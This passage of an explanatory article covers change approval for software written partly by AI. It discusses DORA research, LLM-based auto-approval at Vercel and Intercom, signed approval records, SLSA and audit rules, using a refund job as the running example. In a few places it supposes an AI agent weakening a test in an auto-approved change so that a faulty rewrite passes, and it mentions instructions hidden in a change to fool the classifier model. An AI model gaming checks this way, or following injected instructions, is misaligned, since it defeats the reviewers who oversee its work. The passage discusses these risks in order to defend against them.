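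At the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, a person would catch one or two of the 10 dangerous requests and let the rest run. The chance of catching none would be 23%. At the 5% detection rate from late in a session, that chance would be 60%.

To measure how carefully approvers check requests, an organisation needs some requests that it knows are bad. The shop could occasionally send the manager a fake request, such as one to raise the refund limit to €5,000, and see whether the manager approves it. The manager should know that this will happen, and the fake request must not be able to take effect.

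The shop can also write its real requests more like plans. A manager who reads "The job will pay refunds of up to €500 without a person checking them" can disagree with it. A diff that changes 50 to 500 is accurate, but someone who doesn't read code will probably approve it because the developers seem to know what they are doing.

### Do approval boards prevent failures?

Large companies often send changes to a change advisory board (CAB), a committee that decides whether they can go live. sysdesign-wiki's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) quotes a review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which found that these boards approved over 90% of the major changes they examined. At some firms, the board rejected no changes in 2019.

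The regulator wrote that this raises questions about how effective the boards are. A board that approves every proposal could still prevent bad changes, because staff who know it will question them may fix or withdraw their weaker proposals first. So sysdesign-wiki's stronger claim, that a 100% approval rate is by definition not a control, doesn't follow. Judging the boards requires knowing whether changes fail less often at companies that have them.

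DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has studied this by surveying people who work in technology. The first result comes from the 2014 survey, run by Puppet Labs. Over 9,200 people took part, according to Microsoft's *Happy Happier DevOps*. Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014) reported that, compared with code review by colleagues, outside approval slowed work significantly and did almost nothing for stability.

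The researchers' 2018 book, *Accelerate*, reported much the same. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes its conclusion that outside approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. The book also found that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance, according to study-notes-dge's *Management Practices for Software*.

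DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, based on almost 1,000 responses, found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. Respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers", a group that releases slowly, recovers slowly and has many failed changes.

DORA also found support for an explanation of how approval could make things worse. If releases have to wait, teams put more changes into each one, and larger releases are riskier. Suppose the refund shop's board met once a month and approved 20 changes together. If customers then started getting two refunds each, the developers would have 20 changes to check for the cause instead of one.

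These findings have serious limits:

- **Who answered.** DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and their contacts. It acknowledges that the sample probably leans towards teams familiar with DevOps, an approach that favours frequent, automated releases.
- **What counts as low performance.** Waiting for a board makes releases slower almost by definition, so part of the 2.6 figure says only that waiting takes time.
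- **How DORA measured failures.** Respondents chose from broad ranges, the lowest of which was 0–15% of changes. A board that cut failures from 12% to 6% would have left its company in the same range.
- **Cause and effect.** The survey captured one moment, and its statistical model relied on correlations. DORA itself notes that organisations often add approvals after releases go wrong, so some companies may have had a board because of their failures.

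The surveys are therefore reasonable evidence that boards slow changes down. They are weaker evidence that boards cause failures, and they can't rule out that a good board prevents some.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, its current advice, still draws on the 2019 research. It recommends review by a colleague, supported by automated tests and monitoring, with extra scrutiny for changes flagged early as high-risk. It keeps a role for boards in business decisions that involve a trade-off. That division suits the refund job, because the manager can judge whether the shop should risk €500 refunds (B), but a second developer is much better placed to judge whether the rewritten payment code works (E).

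DORA's more recent work, on AI, includes a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 respondents (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). One result, as summarized in Harvey's *DORA 2025*, is that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability. In June 2026, DORA warned that testing and change approval become bottlenecks when AI speeds up coding, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). DORA will not run a 2026 survey to update these figures (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*).

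More code could also make review by colleagues less reliable. Appajodu and Boyapati's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes a rise of about 30% in code volume at the software company Salesforce, with changes regularly exceeding 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest changes levelled off or fell, although you would expect it to rise if people were reading all of the code.

### Letting software approve low-risk changes

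If people approve most changes without looking closely, a company could stop asking them about the safe ones. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe how the web-hosting company Vercel did this for one large repository. The repository contains Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week.

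Every change at Vercel used to need a person's approval. But over half of the approvals came without a comment, and people approved 18% of the changes in under five minutes. Vercel now has a language model read each change and put it in one of two categories.

| Category | Changes it includes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Authentication, payments, data integrity, security, infrastructure | A person must approve |
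| Low risk | Page design, tests, documentation, refactors (reorganising code without changing what it does), features that are switched off | Software approves, though the author can still ask for a human review |

Two rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files always counts as high risk, and a change to any file with a designated owner always needs human review.

Vercel first had the model label changes without affecting them, then had it show engineers its reasons, and only later let it approve changes. The company also decided in advance to end the trial if the share of changes it had to reverse rose above 5.1%, three times the usual rate.

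Vercel reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 that people reviewed. This doesn't show that skipping review is safer. If both groups had the same underlying reversal rate of 0.39%, there would still be a 7% chance of no reversals among the 671. Engineers could also request a review when unsure, so the reviewed group may have contained trickier changes. Still, Vercel calculates that the true reversal rate for unreviewed changes is probably below 0.6%, which is low for this kind of work.

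Counting reversals misses faults that nobody notices. A misplaced button on a web page is easy to see, but a refund job that underpays one customer in 500 might run for months before anyone reverses the change that caused the error.

The clearest benefit was for high-risk changes. Reviewers' workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of reviews raising a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Reviewers may have paid more attention because they had less to read, though a "high risk" label may also have prompted them to look for security problems. They still approved about 12% of high-risk changes with little apparent scrutiny, almost the same share as before.

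One change during the trial caused an incident, and Vercel had to undo it. The classifier had labelled the change high risk, and a person had then approved it. Phamous and colleagues describe this as the classifier catching the danger and the human letting it through. That seems to overstate what the classifier did, since it had flagged a risky kind of change but hadn't found the fault.

The labels aren't fully reliable either. The model marks 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high risk, and mislabels the rest. Someone could also hide instructions to the model inside a change. Vercel removes invisible characters and never automatically approves changes from untrusted authors. It says the worst result of an attack would be one low-risk change getting through, but it would be more worrying if a high-risk change got through because it was labeled low risk.

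For the refund job, I'd put the payment code, the limit and the tests in files with designated owners, so that no model could classify them as low risk. Tests need this protection because Vercel's scheme treats them as low risk. An agent could weaken a test in a change that software would approve, then submit a faulty rewrite that passes the weakened test. A reviewer might see only the rewrite.

### Do auditors need a person to approve?

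Many software companies have outside auditors examine their controls under SOC 2, a standard for how service providers protect customers' data. Before expanding automated approval, Intercom, which makes customer-service software, worked with its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that the process and its evidence met SOC 2 and other standards, according to Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests*. Intercom's account doesn't include a statement from Schellman.

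Software now approves over 19% of the pull requests in Intercom's two main codebases without a human reviewer. Separate AI agents check whether a change matches its stated purpose, whether its logic is correct and whether it is safe, and the system doesn't approve changes that are too large, complex or broad. Unlike Vercel, Intercom doesn't describe a list of high- and low-risk subjects. Any engineer can ask for a human review, and the engineer who releases a change remains accountable for it.

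During testing, the system flagged a one-line change to some displayed text. Intercom's staff assumed the flag was a mistake until they found that the new wording contradicted a check elsewhere in the code. Change A carries the same risk, and a person reading only one line would be unlikely to notice it.

Intercom's pilot covered just over 100 changes, and the company reversed none of them. With so few changes, the true reversal rate could still be almost 3%. The company also reports that it reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend (the code that runs on its servers), compared with 5.39% of those written by people. These figures don't isolate the effect of approval because they group changes by who wrote them, and engineers may have kept the harder work for themselves.

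A post on tianpan.co (2026) objects that auditors assume an approver has read the code, understood it and can answer for it, so an automated approval leaves out the accountable person the control was meant to provide. Staff at Vercel, including its head of governance, risk and compliance, reply that the standards require changes to be authorised, documented, tested and approved through a consistent process, but don't specifically require a colleague to read each one. Practice seems unsettled. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the community forum of the compliance company Vanta, someone considering AI-only review asks whether others treat an AI's pass or fail as the authorised approval.

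Vercel's reply is persuasive for small design changes, especially since a click after two minutes is poor evidence that anyone understood the code. It is less persuasive for payments, because a model's written reasons don't provide a person who agreed to the risk and can explain why the shop accepted it. A manager who has agreed to a €500 limit can explain that, even if they would have missed a fault in the code.

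Adding more AI reviewers may not catch more bad changes either. Kosli, which sells software for controlling changes, gave six specialist AI reviewers a change with a known flaw that could let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. All six summarised the change correctly, but none reported the flaw, although they had been given the relevant standard. If each had an independent 50% chance of missing it, all six would miss it only once in 64 times, so they probably shared a blind spot. This was a single test by a vendor, but it is a reason not to count six AI approvals as six separate opinions. Kosli now makes its reviewers check one standard at a time and report a result for each.

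An automated approver is itself a process that somebody once approved, like a change approved in advance. Vercel's classifier runs on Google's Gemini, so a new model could change which pull requests skip human review, just as change D could alter how the refund job reads a claim. Vercel tracks the classifier's accuracy every week and tests it against hidden instructions each time it deploys a new version. A shop that let software approve its library updates would need to do the same, and to ask the manager for approval again when the approving model changed.

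## How is an approval recorded so that it can be checked later?

Suppose an accountant asks in August who agreed to let the refund job run. A developer searches the team's chat and finds a message from the manager, dated 2 March: "Refund job approved, thanks everyone." The message is genuine, but it doesn't show which version the manager meant, what the limit was or what evidence the manager had seen.

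If the manager was replying to a link, that link probably now opens the latest code rather than the version from 2 March. Many chat tools also let people edit or delete old messages. A developer may use "approved" to mean "I've read the code", while someone in finance may use it to mean "we can afford this".

A closed ticket (an entry in a system for tracking work) has similar problems. People close tickets when the work is finished, when the ticket duplicates another, or when nobody intends to do the work. Often anyone on the team can close one. If a ticket is closed on 2 March and a developer edits its description in May, it can look as though the manager approved the May text.

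A chat message can still be good evidence if the manager writes "I approve commit 7c1e to run nightly until 2 September" and the chat system keeps the original wording, but most messages don't meet both conditions.

### What a signature has to show

Under the US rules for companies that make drugs and medical devices, a signed electronic record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship (FDA, *21 CFR Part 11*, section 11.50, 2024). The manager's chat message probably shows the name, date and time, but its meaning could be disputed.

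Section 11.70 requires a link between each signature and its record, so that nobody can cut out, copy or move the signature to falsify a record "by ordinary means". It doesn't prescribe a technique, but one good method is to compute the signature from the record's hash. Unlike a scanned signature pasted into a document, a signature made this way fails verification if someone attaches it to different text.

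Under other sections of Part 11, each signature belongs to one person, and the company can't reassign it. The system has to check that the signer has the authority to sign, and it has to keep a time-stamped history in which later changes don't hide earlier information.

However, section 11.70 links the signature only to the record, not to any software. The manager could comply with the rule by signing a document that reads "The refund job may run", and the shop still wouldn't know which refund job it covered. The record therefore needs to identify the job as precisely as the signature identifies the manager.

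### A record for the refund job

The table shows what the manager could have signed on 2 March. The names, numbers and shortened hashes are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approver | J. Smit, operations manager. Signed on 2 March 2026 at 16:20 |
| Authority | The refund policy lets the operations manager approve automated refunds of up to €5,000 a night. The head of finance is the deputy |
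| Decision | The job may run every night from 3 March. This is not a code review |
| Exact version | Commit 7c1e…, with hash 9f3a… for all its files |
| Purpose | Pay small refunds overnight and leave the others to a person |
| Permitted actions | Pay each valid claim under €50 once, send other claims to the refund team and email a nightly report. Pay at most €4,500 a night |
| Permitted data | Refund requests and order histories |
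| Dependencies | 14 libraries, listed by release and hash; the prompt and settings, by hash; the language model, by dated version; the payment service |
| Evidence seen | Test report 31, with its hash. The model misread 2 of 2,000 amounts. A second developer reviewed the code |
| Conditions | All claims are in euros. The model misreads no more than one amount in 1,000. The separate program that checks payments is running |
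| Changes accepted in advance | Library updates and speed rewrites under the change plan of 2 March, identified by its hash |
| Expiry | 2 September 2026. The change plan ends earlier if the developers use up its twelve releases |
| Withdrawal | Anyone on call can stop the job with a switch. Only the manager or deputy can turn it back on |

The authority entry matters because a person can sincerely approve something they have no right to approve. It also makes some later decisions easy. If the finance team wants to raise the nightly cap to €8,000, the manager can't approve that alone, because the policy only lets them approve caps up to €5,000.

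The evidence entry should list what the manager actually saw, even if the developers had more. It should also include the raw numbers, because whoever tests a replacement model in July needs to know how rough the March error rate was. Two mistakes in 2,000 readings is an error rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.36%.

Nobody should edit this record later. When a new version passes the tests in the change plan, the test system adds a signed entry with the new hashes, the results and the original record's number. When the manager accepts something outside the plan, they sign a new record that refers to the original. The accountant can then see which version was running on any night and which decision covered it.

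### The check before each run

A record helps the accountant in August, but it can also stop a bad run if a program reads it first. At 01:50 each night, a program that neither the developers nor the AI agent can edit could do the following:

1. Fetch the record, verify its signature, and confirm that the signer had authority and that nobody has withdrawn the approval.
2. Compare today's date with the expiry date, and test the other conditions, such as whether all the waiting claims are in euros.
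3. Copy the job's files, prompt and settings to a folder that nobody can change. Compute the hashes of the copies and compare them with the record or the latest entry under the change plan.
4. Compare the libraries and the model's version with the list of dependencies. Have the live model read 200 past requests, and stop if it makes more mistakes than the shop tolerates.
5. Ask the payment service and the customer database what the job's account can do, and compare the answers with the permitted actions and data.
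6. If everything matches, run the copy from step 3. Log the record's number, the hashes and the results.
7. If the only mismatch is in the files, prompt, settings or libraries, load the last approved version and repeat steps 1 to 5 on it. If it passes, run it and alert the developers.
8. In any other case, stop the job and alert the person on call.

The copy in step 3 keeps the job from running files that were changed after the check. If the program checked the files at 01:50 and the job loaded them from their usual folder at 02:00, someone could change them in those ten minutes.

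Step 5 checks the job's permissions in the payment service and the database because the job's own files may list fewer permissions than it has. If an administrator has given the job's account access to bank details, only the database records that. Loading an older version of the job wouldn't remove the access, since it would use the same account, so the job has to stop until someone removes the access or the manager approves it.

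If the check can't finish, perhaps because the database doesn't respond, the job shouldn't run. Otherwise, someone could avoid the check by breaking it.

The record needs protection too. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, part of a set of security standards for writing and building software, describes an attacker who changes the stored expectations so that a harmful package passes. It recommends requiring authorisation for such changes, for example from two people. If a developer at the shop could replace the approved hash with the hash of their own version, the comparison in step 3 would always succeed.

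### When going back is unsafe

The last approved version was safe in the conditions of its time, but some of those conditions may have changed. It still seems like a safe choice to return to because a person has already accepted it. UL, a certification company, applies the same idea to cars, advising that a vehicle must be able to return to its previous state if an update fails or stops partway.

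Suppose a new version of the refund job keeps its list of paid claims in a new database table. After a week the shop goes back to the old version, which checks the old table, finds none of the week's payments and tries to make them all again. At €3,000 a night, that is about €21,000. The shop's separate payment program should block the repeats, but a job without such a program would pay those claims twice.

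Going back to an old version with a known security flaw is also a mistake, and the check won't prevent it because the old version's hash will still pass. So the shop should withdraw approval of a flawed version on the day it installs the fix, even though that version is no longer running.

Going back to an earlier version under the same approval record doesn't help if the approval has expired or the manager has withdrawn approval of the whole job. It also doesn't help if the mismatch is in the supplier's model or the job's access to data, because the old code will have the same problem. In these cases stopping the job is better, because a late refund is easier to put right than a wrong one.

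### What signed statements prove

Software can generate much of the record without people filling in forms. A common format is in-toto, an open standard for signed statements about software. Each statement has a subject (the thing it is about), a type and the details. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a checker matches the subject only by its hash, and the name is optional. A statement about the refund job therefore still applies if someone renames the file, but not if they change one character inside it.

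A build statement describes how a finished program came to exist. The build system, which turns source code into something a computer can run, signs a statement with the program's hash, the repository and commit it used, and the build steps. Before installing the refund job, the shop's servers can verify that:

- the program's hash matches the one in the statement
- the signature comes from the shop's own build system
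- the repository, branch and build steps are the expected ones.

If a developer builds a different version on a laptop and copies it to the server, the server rejects that version because it has no valid statement. Under SLSA, the build system should also keep its signing key away from the code it is building, since that code could otherwise sign false statements about itself.

SLSA (2025) introduced the Source Track, a set of requirements that includes rules for review, in a release candidate for version 1.2, which is now the current version. At the highest of the track's four levels, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch. According to SLSA's *Source*, their agreement must cover the final revision, and approval in one repository or branch doesn't carry over to another.

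SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, and a developer who uploads a change counts as one of the two people required to review it. If the AI agent uploads its rewrite of the payment code under its own account, two other people have to review it. An organisation may also give a trusted robot a permanent exception, although SLSA's list of threats recommends two human reviewers even for changes that robots write. Anyone relying on a statement that a change met the two-person requirement therefore needs to know what exceptions the organisation has made.

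The platform that stores the code can sign a short summary giving the revision, the time and the SLSA level the revision met. This summary doesn't have to name the reviewers. SLSA leaves the format of the detailed evidence to each platform, so the accountant might need GitHub's own records to find out who reviewed a commit.

SLSA also requires proof that a rule applied continuously. If an administrator turns off required review for an hour in June and someone adds a commit during that time, the shop can't claim continuous review since March. It has to start a new period from a later commit.

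### What they can't prove

These statements are good evidence of origin but much weaker evidence that anyone understood the code. If a reviewer opens 400 lines of new payment code at 16:58 and approves them at 16:59, the signed statement will still be valid and accurate, because that person did approve that commit at that time.

SLSA documents this limit. It lists "rubber stamping", in which a reviewer approves changes without really reviewing them, as a threat that it doesn't currently address. It also doesn't address changes deliberately made to look harmless, or two trusted people working together to approve a bad change. Slides from an OWASP conference talk, *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, add flaws in business logic to the problems that SLSA doesn't solve on its own. For example, a refund job could have valid signatures and still pay twice for a cancelled order.

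Google's guidance on secure systems says a reviewer has to understand the details of a change and its implications, or ask the author to explain. The approval record can preserve some evidence that this happened. SLSA describes an optional practice in which the platform links the discussion of a change to the accepted revision and prevents later edits to the discussion. If the reviewer asked "What happens at exactly €50?" and the developer then added a test for it, that is decent evidence that the reviewer understood the limit. If a short review has no comments, nobody can show later that it was careful, even if it was.

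The manager's approval can use the same format. The shop could put the record into an in-toto statement with the refund job's hash as its subject, and have the manager sign it. That would link the signature to the record and the record to the software.

### How cars keep their approval through updates

Car makers have a similar problem on a much larger scale. In many countries, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, and the maker then keeps updating the software in cars it has already sold. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) sets rules for these updates.

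The regulation uses an identifier, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation the software must meet, such as the one on steering. According to UL, the maker chooses the identifier. The software company itemis explains that the maker must be able to show at any time which software versions the identifier covers, and must assess whether each update affects the existing approval.

Suppose an identifier for steering covers software version 4.1 on one control unit and version 2.7 on another. An update to the radio doesn't affect steering, so the identifier stays the same. An update to the steering software needs an assessment, which includes checking whether the old test results still cover the car. If the approval has to be extended, the car gets a new identifier.

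Unlike a hash, this identifier can stay the same when a change is harmless. But it only names a list of versions kept by the maker, so it is no more reliable than that list. The refund job could combine the two by linking one approval number to the hashes of every version the manager's decision covers.

A maker that doesn't store the identifier on the car has to declare the software versions to the authority and keep the declaration up to date. The versions must also be easy to read from the car itself, at least through the standard diagnostic port, so an inspector can compare the car with the approval without relying on the maker's paperwork.

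For every update, the maker has to document its purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects any approved system's compliance, and whether the maker asked for approval. The last item is especially useful because most approval systems record only requests, so a decision not to ask leaves no trace. If the shop's developers had to write "We didn't ask the manager, because this only changes a log message", someone could later check whether that was true.

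The approval authority, or its technical service, must keep the formal approval documents available for at least ten years after the maker stops producing that type of vehicle. The maker must do the same with any additional material it opened for inspection. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* describes a 2026 proposal to add provisions on software identifiers to 13 vehicle regulations, including this one.

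### When auditors can rely on an old test

Auditors often have to decide whether last year's evidence still applies to this year's software. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the US, calls its method for automated controls "benchmarking". The method relies on the fact that programs don't make mistakes from fatigue or forgetfulness, as people do.

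PCAOB's *AS 2201* lets an auditor rely on an earlier test of an automated control if the auditor verifies that the control hasn't changed since that test. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them.

Suppose an auditor tests the refund job's limit in 2026 with claims of €49.99, €50 and €50.01, and finds in 2027 that the hash of the code is the same. The matching hash doesn't prove that the limit stayed in place between the two audits, because someone could have raised it in May, paid a friend €400 and restored the old code in June. The auditor also needs the general controls to show that nobody could easily have done this.

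The code may also depend on other data. The PCAOB's example is a program that calculates interest correctly but takes its rates from a table. If the refund limit is in a settings file, the auditor has to check that file as well.

The standard suggests using a report of when the company last compiled its programs (converted them into runnable form) as evidence that a program hasn't changed. A hash is better evidence, because a date shows when someone built the program but not what is in it.

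Benchmarking works best for stable programs, especially purchased software that the customer can't alter. The customer also can't alter a language model that runs on a supplier's computers, but the supplier can replace it at any time. The PCAOB's separate rule for outside services says that if a significant period has passed since the supplier's own auditor tested its controls, the company's auditor should ask management whether it knows of any changes. The answer is useful only if management would have noticed any changes.

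The standard also requires the auditor to test a control directly, rather than treat a lack of errors as proof that it works. If no customer claimed more than €50 between March and August, five months without a wrong payment don't show whether the limit would have stopped one.

Eventually the auditor has to test the control again even if nobody has changed it. The PCAOB doesn't set a fixed interval, but the auditor should consider how serious an error would be and whether the business has changed. In its example, a control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts stops working when negative amounts appear.

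The refund job could fail in this way. Suppose the shop's order system starts recording refunds as negative numbers, so a claim for €430 arrives as −430. The job finds that the amount is less than 50 and pays the customer €430. The code, the settings, the model and the job's powers all still match the record. Every earlier version has the same fault, so reverting to one wouldn't help. The nightly check would catch the error only if somebody had added "all amounts are positive" to the conditions.
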